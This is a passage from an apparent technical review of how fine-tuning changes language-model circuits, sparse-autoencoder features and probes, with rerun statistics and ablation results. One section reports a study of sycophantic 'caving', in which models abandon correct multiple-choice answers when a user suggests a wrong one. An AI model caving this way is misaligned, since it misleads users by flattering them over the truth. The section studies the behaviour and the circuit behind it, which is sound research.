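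The scores researchers use to choose between circuits aren't fully reliable either. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four automatic methods. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, the circuit that scored better on the usual measure was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. Researchers compute this score by replacing everything outside the circuit, which also changes the inputs to the components inside it.

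Circuits can be compared without a strict cutoff for which connections belong to them. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scores every connection by how much performance changes when it is ablated, then compares two tasks by the rank correlation of these scores. Sun compared addition problems of different lengths within one model, but the same method could compare one task across two checkpoints.

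### The rerun band

None of these methods alone shows how much two models would differ if the developer had only repeated the fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that they trained to call software functions. They used the base model's SAE for every checkpoint and ran each checkpoint on the same 500 pieces of general text. For every feature $i$ at layer 14 and feature $j$ at layer 22, they multiplied the two activations at the end of each text and averaged the products. The 10,000 pairs with the largest averages are the edges of a co-activation graph, which links features that tend to be active together. The displacement between two checkpoints is $1 - J$, where $J$ is the Jaccard overlap of their edges.

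Each type of training was repeated with different random seeds. The rerun band is the range of displacements between these repeated runs, and a change counts as outside the band if it is larger than all of those displacements.

| Training | Displacement between reruns | Displacement from the base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
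| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| RL, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

SFT replaced about 300 of the 10,000 edges, while two SFT runs differed from each other by about 185. Variation between runs is therefore more than half as large as the apparent effect of SFT, but the rest of the effect is well beyond chance. SFT also fell outside its band on Llama-3.1-8B, where the displacement was about 0.045 from the base and at most 0.026 between reruns. DPO was at the edge of its band, and the number of runs outside the band didn't rise steadily with training. The light RL training was inside its band.

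Building the base model's graph on a different type of graphics processor (GPU) displaced it by 0.037, about as much as repeating the training did. In an earlier analysis that mixed GPU types, the number of DPO runs outside the band rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training got longer. Chen and colleagues withdrew that finding after rebuilding all the graphs on one type of GPU.

### What four reruns can prove

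The original SFT run lies 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns. But those distances come from only four reruns, which limits how small a p-value they can support.

If SFT changes the graph no more than chance does, the base model should look like one more rerun, which gives five interchangeable checkpoints. A checkpoint is the odd one out if it is less similar to each of the others than any two of the others are to each other. At most one checkpoint can be the odd one out. If A and B both were, then for any third checkpoint C, A would be less similar to C than B is, and B would be less similar to C than A is, which is impossible. Each of the five is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that it is the base model is at most 1 in 5.

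With $k$ reruns, the p-value can't be lower than $1/(k+1)$. A larger displacement doesn't lower this limit, and neither does counting the six pairs that four reruns give. Reaching the customary 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later made 20 SFT runs, all of which fell outside the band, so $p \le 1/21$. This calculation assumes the base model is interchangeable with the runs, which is a simplification because they all started from it.

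Comparing two types of training takes fewer runs. After 29 steps, all four SFT reruns had moved further from the base than any of the four DPO runs. Eight runs can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and only two of these separate the groups completely, so the probability of complete separation by chance is 1/35. But DPO used a learning rate ten times lower, so the difference may not come from the objective.

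A result inside the band doesn't prove that the models are the same. Suppose training replaces the same $s$ edges in every run, plus $r$ others that vary by chance. Each trained model then differs from the base by $s + r$ edges, and two trained models differ from each other by $2r$. The base falls outside the band only if $s$ is larger than $r$, so up to half of the change could be the same in every run without this comparison detecting it. The RL runs certainly learned something, since accuracy on function calls rose from 53% to about 89%.

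The width of the band also depends on the texts. The RL runs differed from one another so much more on function-calling prompts that even the SFT change fell inside their band. That test could not have detected an effect of the expected size, so its result is not evidence that RL left the model unchanged on the task used for RL.

### A signature that was already in the base

In the graph of an RL-trained model, the top 1% of active features at layer 22 received 42.9% of the total edge weight, compared with about 33% when the weights were randomly reassigned. The figure for the base model was 42.7%, and nearly all the top features were the same, so the concentration was already present before RL. Looking only at the trained checkpoint would not have shown this. Chen and colleagues call this comparison a matched-base control. They attribute to training only the change from the base model, measured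 with the same SAE and the same texts.

Another control replaced the SAE with random directions. The SFT change was just as clear along these directions, relative to the variation among RL runs. Detecting the change therefore doesn't require meaningful features, although describing it does.

### Displacement is not a new mechanism

SFT removed some edges that every RL run kept, and most of these led to a single feature that responds to numbers, spaces and markup. To test whether SFT had cut this feature's connections, Chen and colleagues ablated two of the features that feed it. This raised its activation by 5.7% after SFT, compared with 4.9% in the base model. The causal link hadn't weakened, although the features were active together less often or less strongly after SFT.

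They also ran a larger preplanned test on 4,816 new texts. They took the layer-14 features that had edges only in the SFT graph and replaced their activations with those from other texts. This changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much on average as doing the same with random features that were active about equally often (3.5 times by the median). If SFT had built a new mechanism from these features, replacing their activations should have a larger effect in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to features found only in the base graph. The relative effect was slightly smaller in the SFT model, both with 10,000 edges and with 5,000. With 2,000 edges, the test failed its validity check. SFT reproducibly changed which features are active together, but the causal tests don't support the claim that it changed the mechanism.

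### Rechecking a finding on a new checkpoint

A researcher who wants to know whether a circuit, feature or probe still holds after further training can proceed as follows.

1. Express the finding as a number, such as a probe's accuracy or the effect of an ablation. Measure it in the base model and the new checkpoint with the same instrument, texts and type of GPU.
2. Check the instrument on the new checkpoint. An SAE should still reconstruct the activations, and a circuit should reproduce the new model's answers on prompts that played no part in finding it.
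3. Repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds if possible, and compare the change with the differences between runs. Four reruns give a useful idea of the scale, and 19 can support $p \le 0.05$ if all of them fall outside the band. With only one released checkpoint, report the difference without attributing it to the type of training.
4. If the change is inside the band, report that the test found no difference, and state how large a difference it could have found.
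5. If the claim is about a mechanism, exchange the relevant activations or weights in both directions. Test a change in the late layers after the base model's early layers as well as after the new ones.

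## What fine-tuning does to circuits

The first studies to look inside models before and after fine-tuning reached similar conclusions. Jain and others (2024) trained small transformers on artificial tasks whose rules they knew, then fine-tuned them on related tasks. Some of the original skills seemed to disappear, but pruning and probing showed that they were usually still there. Fine-tuning had added a "wrapper", a small change that affected how the model used a skill. A little more training could bring the skill back.

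Lee and others (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium write less toxic text. According to the summary in Gupta and Gupta's *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), DPO bypassed the model's pretrained abilities without removing them. Prakash and others (2024) studied entity tracking, in which a model reads what several boxes contain and then names the contents of one. A Llama model and its fine-tuned versions used largely the same circuit, which worked better after fine-tuning. Chhabra and others (2024) found that fine-tuning GPT-2 on the John and Mary task similarly strengthened the existing mechanism and added a few components to it.

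Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that such studies often chose tasks the model could already do, or fine-tuned on general data. GPT-2 gets about 98% of the John and Mary sentences right before fine-tuning, so it has little left to learn. They therefore chose arithmetic tasks that the base model did badly, and compared the circuits' connections as well as their components.

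### How connections get their scores

Researchers call a circuit's components its nodes and the connections between them its edges. The direct way to test an edge is to change only what one component receives from another and run the model again. GPT-2 has 32,491 edges and larger models have about a million, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), so testing every edge this way soon takes too much compute.

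Wang and colleagues estimate the effects by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a version of attribution patching that scores edges instead of neurons. Each example consists of a clean prompt, such as "12 + 7 =", and a corrupted one, such as "12 − 7 =". The score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$s(u \to v) = \left| \left(z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L_k \right|.$$

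The first factor is the change in $u$'s output between the two prompts. The second is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $v$'s input, averaged over $m$ points on the path from the clean to the corrupted activations.

Averaging is needed because $L$ often measures how far the model's output is from its output on the clean prompt. At the clean prompt this distance is at its minimum, zero, so the gradient there is also zero, and using that gradient alone would give every edge a score of 0. Suppose the loss grows as $t^2$ as $t$ goes from 0 (clean) to 1 (corrupted), so the true effect is 1. The gradient is $2t$, and its average over $t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8$ and $1$ is 1.2, which is close enough to rank edges by. Wang and colleagues also use five points, and keep the 5% of edges with the highest scores.

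### Arithmetic that the base model did badly

Researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on five kinds of problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. Fine-tuning with their largest standard adapter raised accuracy from 16–40% to 80–99%. At ten checkpoints during fine-tuning, they identified a circuit for each task using problems held out from training.

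One study measured change by counting the nodes and edges that entered or left a circuit between one checkpoint and the next, then dividing by the number in the initial circuit. On three of the tasks, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Both rates fell as training went on. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and the earliest layers changed very little.

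Part of the gap between edges and nodes probably comes from how changes are counted. In a circuit built by ranking edges, a head normally stays as long as one of its edges does. If fine-tuning replaces three of a head's ten edges, the node still counts as unchanged. Nodes would therefore look stable even if edges were replaced at random, so the ratio of edge change to node change is weak evidence on its own that fine-tuning works mainly by rewiring.

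A second experiment is more convincing. Wang and colleagues picked the five layers where edges had changed most, started again from the base model and gave those layers larger LoRA adapters. Accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when the larger adapters went to five random layers. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for the random layers, and the differences on the other tasks were smaller. The edge changes evidently carried some information about where the model needed to change.

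### Whether starting ability explains the disagreement

On this account, a model that can already do a task only has to strengthen its circuit, while a model that can't has to build new connections. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They applied SFT to Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on one task at a time, usually together with a second task that the model had to keep. They measured how far the circuit had moved by summing the absolute change in each edge's causal effect over all edges. Circuits for tasks the model had already mastered moved less than the others.

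Fine-tuning can change a circuit even when the model already performs the task well. One task was to supply the right pronoun, as in "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" (he). The model's accuracy was above 85% before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), yet SFT replaced many of the circuit's most important components. The circuit still changed substantially in a test where the model started at 100%.

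This distance doesn't distinguish between strengthening effects and moving them. If three edges have effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and training doubles them all, the distance is 0.7. Moving an effect of 0.35 from one edge to another also gives 0.7. The first change strengthens the same circuit, as Prakash and others described, while the second produces a different circuit. The replaced components are therefore better evidence of movement than the distance.

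*Navigating by Old Maps* also tests whether it helps to locate the circuit for a task and then train only that part, as many model-editing methods do. The researchers found the 800 most important components for arithmetic in the original model and fine-tuned only those. This worked no better than training 800 components chosen at random. Accuracy was substantially higher when they chose which parts of the original model to train using the circuit from a model that had already gone through ordinary SFT. Wang and colleagues also used the circuit after fine-tuning to choose layers.

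A circuit found in the base model seems to be a poor guide to which weights supervised fine-tuning should change. It may still be a good description of how the model does the task after fine-tuning, because components that already work well don't need new weights.

### The same heads after very different gains

A low starting score can mean that the model lacks the necessary computation, or that it has the computation but doesn't use it. Gupta and Gupta studied an example of the second case. They gave models a text that contradicted a fact the models knew, asked about that fact, and recorded whether the answer followed the text or the model's memory.

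They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways: five kinds of RL, three kinds of SFT, and DPO. The RL method was GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. For six of the nine models, they switched off each of the 336 attention heads in turn to find the eight that mattered most for following the text.

After DPO, seven of the top eight heads were the same as in the starting model, and three more DPO runs with different seeds also kept seven. The SFT models kept seven, and the RL models kept all eight. Two random sets of eight heads would share 0.2 heads on average. In a 3-billion-parameter model, among answers that followed either the text or memory, DPO raised the share that followed the text from 36% to 96% on the kind of question it trained on. All of that model's top eight heads stayed the same.

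This gain is larger than some in the arithmetic experiments and began from a similarly low accuracy, so starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation. A better explanation may be that the Qwen models could already copy an answer from a text and just had to do it more often, while Pythia couldn't do the sums. Neither study tested this directly. The studies also compared different things. Gupta and Gupta compared heads, which were the more stable part in the arithmetic experiments too.

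High overlap between the circuits found before and after fine-tuning doesn't always show that fine-tuning preserved them, because a method that returns nearly the same components for every task will also return them after fine-tuning. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports Jaccard overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between circuits found with integrated gradients for different tasks in Gemma 2 models. The circuits for Boolean logic and the John and Mary task were identical. Circuits made of individual neurons overlapped by at most 0.19, except those for two closely related sets of exam questions.

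Gupta and Gupta found that the top eight attention heads for recalling a fact when no text contradicted it included none of the heads for following a contradictory text. Removing the text-following heads hurt text-following 19 times as much as it hurt recall.

The result for RL is less informative. RL hardly changed how often the model followed the text, so it is unsurprising that the heads didn't change either. On 61% of the training questions, all the answers in a group earned the same reward, so those questions gave GRPO no training signal.

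They also computed a direction from the starting model alone, by taking its average activations when it followed the text and subtracting those when it followed memory. Adding this direction to the starting model produced 35% of DPO's gain with little effect on other abilities. Subtracting it from the trained models removed much of their tendency to follow the text. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the subtraction apparently suppressed an ability the starting model already had, along with the gain from training. The SFT model ended at 27%, compared with 47% for the untouched starting model in the steering tests.

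The evidence that grammar circuits survive fine-tuning is more indirect. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching to measure how much each attention head contributes to matching a verb to its subject in each language. Correlating the results across languages showed that those with verb endings for person and number rely on similar heads. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning changed these correlations only slightly and in no consistent direction. But the paper didn't compare the heads of a base model with those of its tuned version. If tuning had moved agreement to new heads in every language at once, the correlations between languages would have stayed the same.

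### SFT compared with RL

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RL for training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. To find a circuit, they learned a mask over the model's 576 attention heads. The mask replaces some heads' activations with those from an altered prompt, for example one with the answer key swapped. They trained it to replace as few heads' activations as possible while still making the model give the altered prompt's answer.

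| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of the base model's circuit kept | Share expected from a random set of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 297 | | |
| After SFT | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| After SFT and RL | about 296 | 68% | 51% |

They conclude that RL preserves circuits better than SFT, which would help explain why models often forget less under RL. The last column makes the figures less impressive. Each circuit includes about half of all the heads, so large overlaps arise by chance, and the SFT circuit's overlap is barely above that level. Either SFT reorganised the circuit almost completely or the masks are unstable. Training a second mask on the unchanged base model would help distinguish these explanations.

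The RL model was also trained from an SFT model, so the comparison doesn't treat SFT and RL as alternatives. RL could end up closer to the base only by bringing back heads that SFT had dropped. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that this happened. In the runs with the highest scores on the new task, the share of base heads kept rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second pass through the data with RL, while it fell from 63.5% to 59.0% with SFT. But the rise amounts to eight heads, and they tested only one model without measuring how much results vary between reruns, so chance could account for it. The RL model also learned the new task more slowly, so it may have changed less because it had learned less.

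In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for new heads in models trained to reason at length before answering. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on solutions to mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with GRPO. Every 100 steps, they used problems from the AIME, a competition for school students, to find a circuit in the model. SFT added many heads to the circuit. About half of them appeared in the first 100 steps, and most were still there at the end. GRPO added few heads, which entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

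Other models had been trained on a stronger model's written solutions, a method known as distillation. In these models, about two-thirds of the base model's heads and all its MLPs remained in the circuit, alongside many new heads. This again suggests that fine-tuning extends old circuits more than it replaces them.

It isn't clear how many of these heads are really new. The circuits for the base and reasoning models came from different prompts, with each model's typical way of starting an answer used as its own clean text and as the other model's corrupted text. Different examples can produce different circuits even in an unchanged model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that, in GPT-2, a circuit found on one task failed on another, while a circuit found on a mixture of both worked for both. A head can also count as new because its score rose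 from just below the cutoff to just above it. Neither problem explains why SFT and GRPO differed so much.

The ablations gave mixed results. Removing new heads from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model lowered its score by one problem out of 30 on the 2024 AIME (from 30.0% to 26.6%) and by three problems on the 2025 AIME. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the same kind of ablation raised the 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. After SFT, removing about ten new heads often brought scores close to zero. But removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions also brought every score of the smaller distilled model to zero, so a collapse doesn't prove that the removed heads specialise in reasoning.

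### Cue-following from pretraining to RL

Developers often fine-tune a model in several stages, such as SFT followed by DPO and then RL. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) follows one circuit through the stages of training in two public model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, with further tests on four other families. The paper studies a form of sycophancy it calls caving, in which a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly switches to option B when the user adds "I think the answer is B".

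Gupta and colleagues used four kinds of misleading cue: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong answer. Researchers usually treat these as separate biases. To test whether they share a circuit, Gupta and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, replacing its output with its output on the same question without the cue. They then ranked the heads by how many answers this corrected. Patching the top eight heads together corrected 69–92% of the answers in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while patching random sets of eight corrected at most 8%. In two of the models, they also chose heads without using one kind of cue, and patching those heads still corrected 60–98% of the errors that cue caused.

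The circuit was less compact in a model with 14 billion parameters, where patching the top eight heads corrected only 44% of the errors. Patching also helped much less when the models answered in their own words, correcting 16% of the errors in one model and 7% in another.

#### The heads before alignment

Restoring the base model's weights in these heads barely changed cue-following, though it should have weakened it if alignment training had built the behavior into them. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for six of the heads into Tulu 3 after SFT. Three were "readers", which attend to the letter of the suggested option, and three were "writers", which have a large effect on the answer but mostly attend elsewhere. The model followed the suggestion on 81–82% of the test items with the old weights and on 80% without them. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate was 95–99%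 with the old weights, compared with 100% before.

A null result like this is informative only if copying weights can change behaviour. Copying the first 12 layers of the SFT model into the base model raised caving in chat format from 21% to 90%, which shows that it can. However, a copied head still receives its inputs from the rest of the fine-tuned model. The experiment therefore shows that the difference between base and aligned models doesn't lie in these particular weights, but it doesn't show what inputs the heads receive from other layers.

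Base models also cave, before any alignment training. They rarely show it in chat format because most of them can hardly answer questions in that format. On questions written as plain text, Llama 3.1 8B caved 75% of the time before instruction tuning and 58% after. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 71% and 25%. Of the six models compared this way, only OLMo 2 7B caved more after tuning, rising from 33% to 43%, and that increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored full written answers. If they had tested only in chat format, alignment would have seemed to increase caving in four of the six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

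#### What 200 examples can do

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model for 50 steps on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none containing a misleading cue, to see what makes the circuit work in chat format. The model then caved to such cues on 86–94% of test items, compared with 80% for Tulu 3's SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads found earlier in Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama corrected 54–73% of these errors, while patching random heads corrected at most 3%. Even fine-tuning on 200 programming examples made the model cave in 81–91% of cases, although the eight heads accounted for less of it.

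The base model could do something similar without fine-tuning. Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised its rate of caving from 22% to 69%. Patching the readers and writers corrected about half of the errors that the dialogue caused, and the writers accounted for nearly all of that correction. This is the most direct evidence that the circuit exists before alignment, because the base model's weights were unchanged.

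The chat format made a difference. The researchers rewrote the same eight exchanges as plain questions and answers, without user and assistant markers. Without a cue, the model answered 41 items correctly in both versions. With a cue, it gave in on 19 of them after the chat turns and on none after the plain ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the 41 items came from only 11 questions, but it fits the fine-tuning result. A small amount of training can activate an existing circuit in a new format without teaching the behaviour that the circuit produces.

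#### What RL changes

In both Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, an RL stage follows DPO. Thirteen tests compared the models before and after RL, measuring how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option. The cue's effect grew in 12 of them, and the increase was statistically significant in 11. In the 7B and 8B models, it grew by 4 to 12 percentage points. The only test without an increase was on Tulu 3 70B, whose weights RL had changed 45 times less than those of the 8B model.

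To find out how RL had this effect, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the two stages. An attention pattern determines which positions a head takes information from. In the six layers just below the readers, each model used the pattern the other produced on the same prompt and computed everything else with its own weights. The researchers then measured $M$, the share of the difference between the two models that the swap closed, where 1 means a model reached the other's level.

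For suggested answers, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both families and in both directions, so most of the difference between the stages depended on which positions these layers attended to. Swapping only the queries, which each position uses to find relevant earlier positions, transferred 54–57% of the difference in OLMo. Queries also had the largest effect in Tulu, but the other parts of the calculation had nearly as much.

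For the first round of controls, Gupta and colleagues had decided beforehand that the chosen layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as any set of layers outside the circuit. Tulu didn't meet this criterion, because some of the random sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer, and these moved 63–74% of the difference. In a second round that also excluded the writers' layer, none of the 20 new random sets in each family moved as much as 30%. The swap also worked on most of the held-out cues, with $M$ between 0.48 and 0.78 in the three cases with a measurable difference to move.

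RL doesn't necessarily make a model more sensitive to cues. Meta's instruction-tuned model and Tulu 3 share the same Llama 3.1 8B base, but cues affected Meta's model 15 to 16 points less than they affected Tulu 3 after RL. We therefore can't predict what a given training recipe will do to a circuit from the base model alone.

### What stays, what changes and when parts are new

When the base model can already carry out the computation, the most important heads usually keep their role. The best evidence is Gupta and Gupta's eight heads, supported by a control task and several seeds, and the cue-following circuit, which the researchers tested in the base model's own weights. The main evidence against this comes from *Navigating by Old Maps*, where pronoun circuits lost many of their components even though the model was already good at the task. That paper defines components more finely, as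 single weight matrices within a head or MLP, so a head could keep its role while some of its matrices dropped out of the circuit.

Fine-tuning changes how strongly a circuit acts, and when it is used, much more easily than it changes which heads make up the circuit. Fifty steps of training made the cue-following heads active in chat format, and RL then made the same cues more effective. A researcher who finds a circuit in a base model can therefore reasonably look for it in the same heads after fine-tuning, but has to measure its effect again in the format the fine-tuned model uses. A test on plain text could show a weaker circuit after tuning even if its effect in conversation had grown.

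Fine-tuning probably changes connections more than heads, though how much more is uncertain because of how researchers count them. A complete description of a circuit needs to include its connections, because a head may keep its position and its effect on the answer but receive its information from different places.

Fine-tuning adds new components to circuits mainly when it trains the model on tasks the base model does badly, such as arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. SFT seems to add more of them than RL. In the reasoning experiments, many appeared within the first 100 steps, so a circuit map of the base model can be incomplete after even a short SFT run.

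## Whether feature dictionaries and probes still work after fine-tuning

Researchers would like to reuse sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes from one checkpoint to the next, because training a new SAE takes a lot of compute and training a new probe takes labelled examples. But both apply fixed weights to a model's activations, so both could stop working when fine-tuning changes those activations. The evidence looks contradictory at first. The features an SAE finds in a text can change drastically after brief fine-tuning, while a probe trained on a base model often works about as well on models derived from it.

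### What a frozen dictionary computes

An SAE turns an activation vector $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$ (the code), and turns the code back into an approximate activation vector $\hat h$:

$$p = W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i > \tau_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

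$p_i$ is large when $h$ points in the direction that feature $i$ responds to. The feature is active only if $p_i$ exceeds its threshold $\tau_i$. Some SAEs have no learned thresholds and instead keep the $k$ largest values of $p$. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant.

When a researcher applies a frozen SAE to a fine-tuned model, only the activations $h$ change. The reconstruction $\hat h$ may become inaccurate because $h$ now varies in directions that the dictionary doesn't cover. It may also stay accurate while the same text activates different features, which a test of reconstruction doesn't detect.

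### Base dictionaries in chat models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) summarises two earlier tests of whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model works on the chat model. In 2024, Kissane and others replaced a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remained. For Mistral-7B, an SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. But for Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

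Galichin and others (2026) tested pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. SAEs trained on the base models reconstructed the chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse. The base features still mattered in the chat models, but they were active in different patterns, a change Galichin and others call feature drift. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, so they would have to recheck these labels even if the reconstruction were perfect.

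In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of model, the diffusion language model Dream-7B, which starts from a fully masked text and fills in the words over many steps, in any order. They trained one SAE on the base version and another, with identical settings, on the instruction-tuned version, then inserted each into the instruction-tuned model at six layers. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two SAEs had almost the same effect on the model's loss, though this doesn't show that the same features were active. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the other, especially while the model was writing answers to instructions. The deepest states have the most direct effect on the model's output, so it makes sense that training a model to answer differently would change them most.

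### Nearly the same activations, very different codes

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared the codes directly. Chopra took Gemma 3 1B, a small model that Google had already instruction-tuned, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each of four tasks, using 2,000 examples for three of the tasks and 50 for the fourth. A frozen SAE with 262,144 features, trained on the starting model, then encoded the activations of both versions on 100 new texts per task (13 for the fourth). The table shows the average cosine between the starting and fine-tuned models, where 1 means the same direction.

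| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The cosine similarity of the activations stayed at or above 0.96 throughout, but for logical inference the similarity of the codes at layer 22 fell to 0.557. More than half of that drop came within the first 400 examples, after which the similarity was 0.740. The gap between activations and codes also appeared with smaller dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

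A cosine of 0.96 sounds like near-identity, but it corresponds to a turn of 16 degrees. If $h$ has length 1 and its length doesn't change, the new vector is

$$h' = 0.96\,h + 0.28\,u,$$

where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $h$, because $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$. So the turn adds a perpendicular part 0.28 times as long as the vector itself.

Ignoring constants, the input to a feature with unit direction $w$ changes from $w \cdot h$ to $0.96\,(w \cdot h) + 0.28\,(w \cdot u)$. If the input was 0.12 and the threshold is 0.10, the new input can be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.39, depending on the angle between $w$ and $u$. The feature may therefore switch off or become three times as strong. A feature whose input was 0 may switch on, because its input can rise to 0.28.

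For most features the shift is much smaller. Gemma's activations have 1,152 dimensions, so if $u$ pointed in a random direction, a typical feature's input would move by about $0.28/\sqrt{1152} \approx 0.008$. But with 262,144 features, even small shifts can move many of them across their thresholds. Fine-tuning can also concentrate its changes in particular directions, and features that line up with those directions shift much further. At layer 22, a single direction accounted for 33% of the variance of the change that training on logical inference caused.

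When one active feature replaces another, the code changes more than the activation vector does. The dictionary has over 200 times as many features as the vector has dimensions, so it can contain several that point in nearly the same direction. If one of these replaces another, the reconstruction hardly changes, but the two features are separate entries in the code, with no overlap. If 18 equally strong features are active and 8 are replaced by others, the cosine between the old and new codes is 10/18, or 0.56.

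The cosine of 0.96 may also overstate how similar the activations are. A few coordinates in the residual stream have very large values and can dominate the cosine. Suppose 90% of every activation's squared length comes from a part that is the same for all texts and doesn't change in fine-tuning. The cosine for the whole vector is then 0.96 even if the cosine for the remaining 10% is only 0.6, since $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96$. An SAE subtracts a constant before encoding, which may remove much of the shared part and expose the change in the rest. Chopra didn't measure how large the shared part is in Gemma, so it isn't clear how much of the gap this explains.

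The large fall in the codes doesn't show that the dictionary became useless, because Chopra doesn't report reconstruction errors for the fine-tuned models or how much the codes would differ between two identical training runs.

Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts features mainly in early layers, because training on harmful requests flipped 30 features between active and inactive at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the analysis took the ten most-flipped features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts only show that there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The codes for this task changed much more at layer 22 (cosine 0.707) than at layer 7 (0.898), which suggests the opposite conclusion. The claim that fine-tuning disrupts programming features in tasks without any programming is also based on only five features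 for mathematics and four for logical inference.

### One dictionary for a whole RL run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single SAE on activations from the starting model and all its RL checkpoints so that the dictionary wouldn't be outdated. This makes it possible to follow features over time, but it doesn't test whether a dictionary trained only on the starting model would still work after RL.

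Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 600 steps. At layer 27, the second-to-last, the set of active features drifted smoothly from the starting set, ending with a Jaccard overlap of 0.716. If the two sets are the same size, they share about 83% of their features. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.060 at layer 27 and 0.013 at layer 6. The dictionary already missed 52% of the variance in layer 27's activations before training and missed 54% afterwards, so training made it only slightly worse.

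The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas, while those that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problems. Du and colleagues then added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activations. This raised the share of problems the model answered correctly in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL model's 17.5%. When right answers in the wrong format also counted, the starting model scored 27.5%, the steered model 33.3% and the RL model 30.8%. Short RL had mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, through directions that already had this effect in the starting model. Longer training also improved the mathematics, raising the score that ignores format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

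The features that RL strengthens depend partly on the algorithm. The features that two RL algorithms weakened most overlapped fairly well (a Jaccard overlap of 0.61), but those they strengthened most overlapped much less (0.28).

RL can also change a model so little that the base model's feature dictionaries and probes almost certainly still work. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that the activations of models trained from a base by RL alone had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's activations, an angle of at most about 1 degree.

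### Dictionaries that go stale

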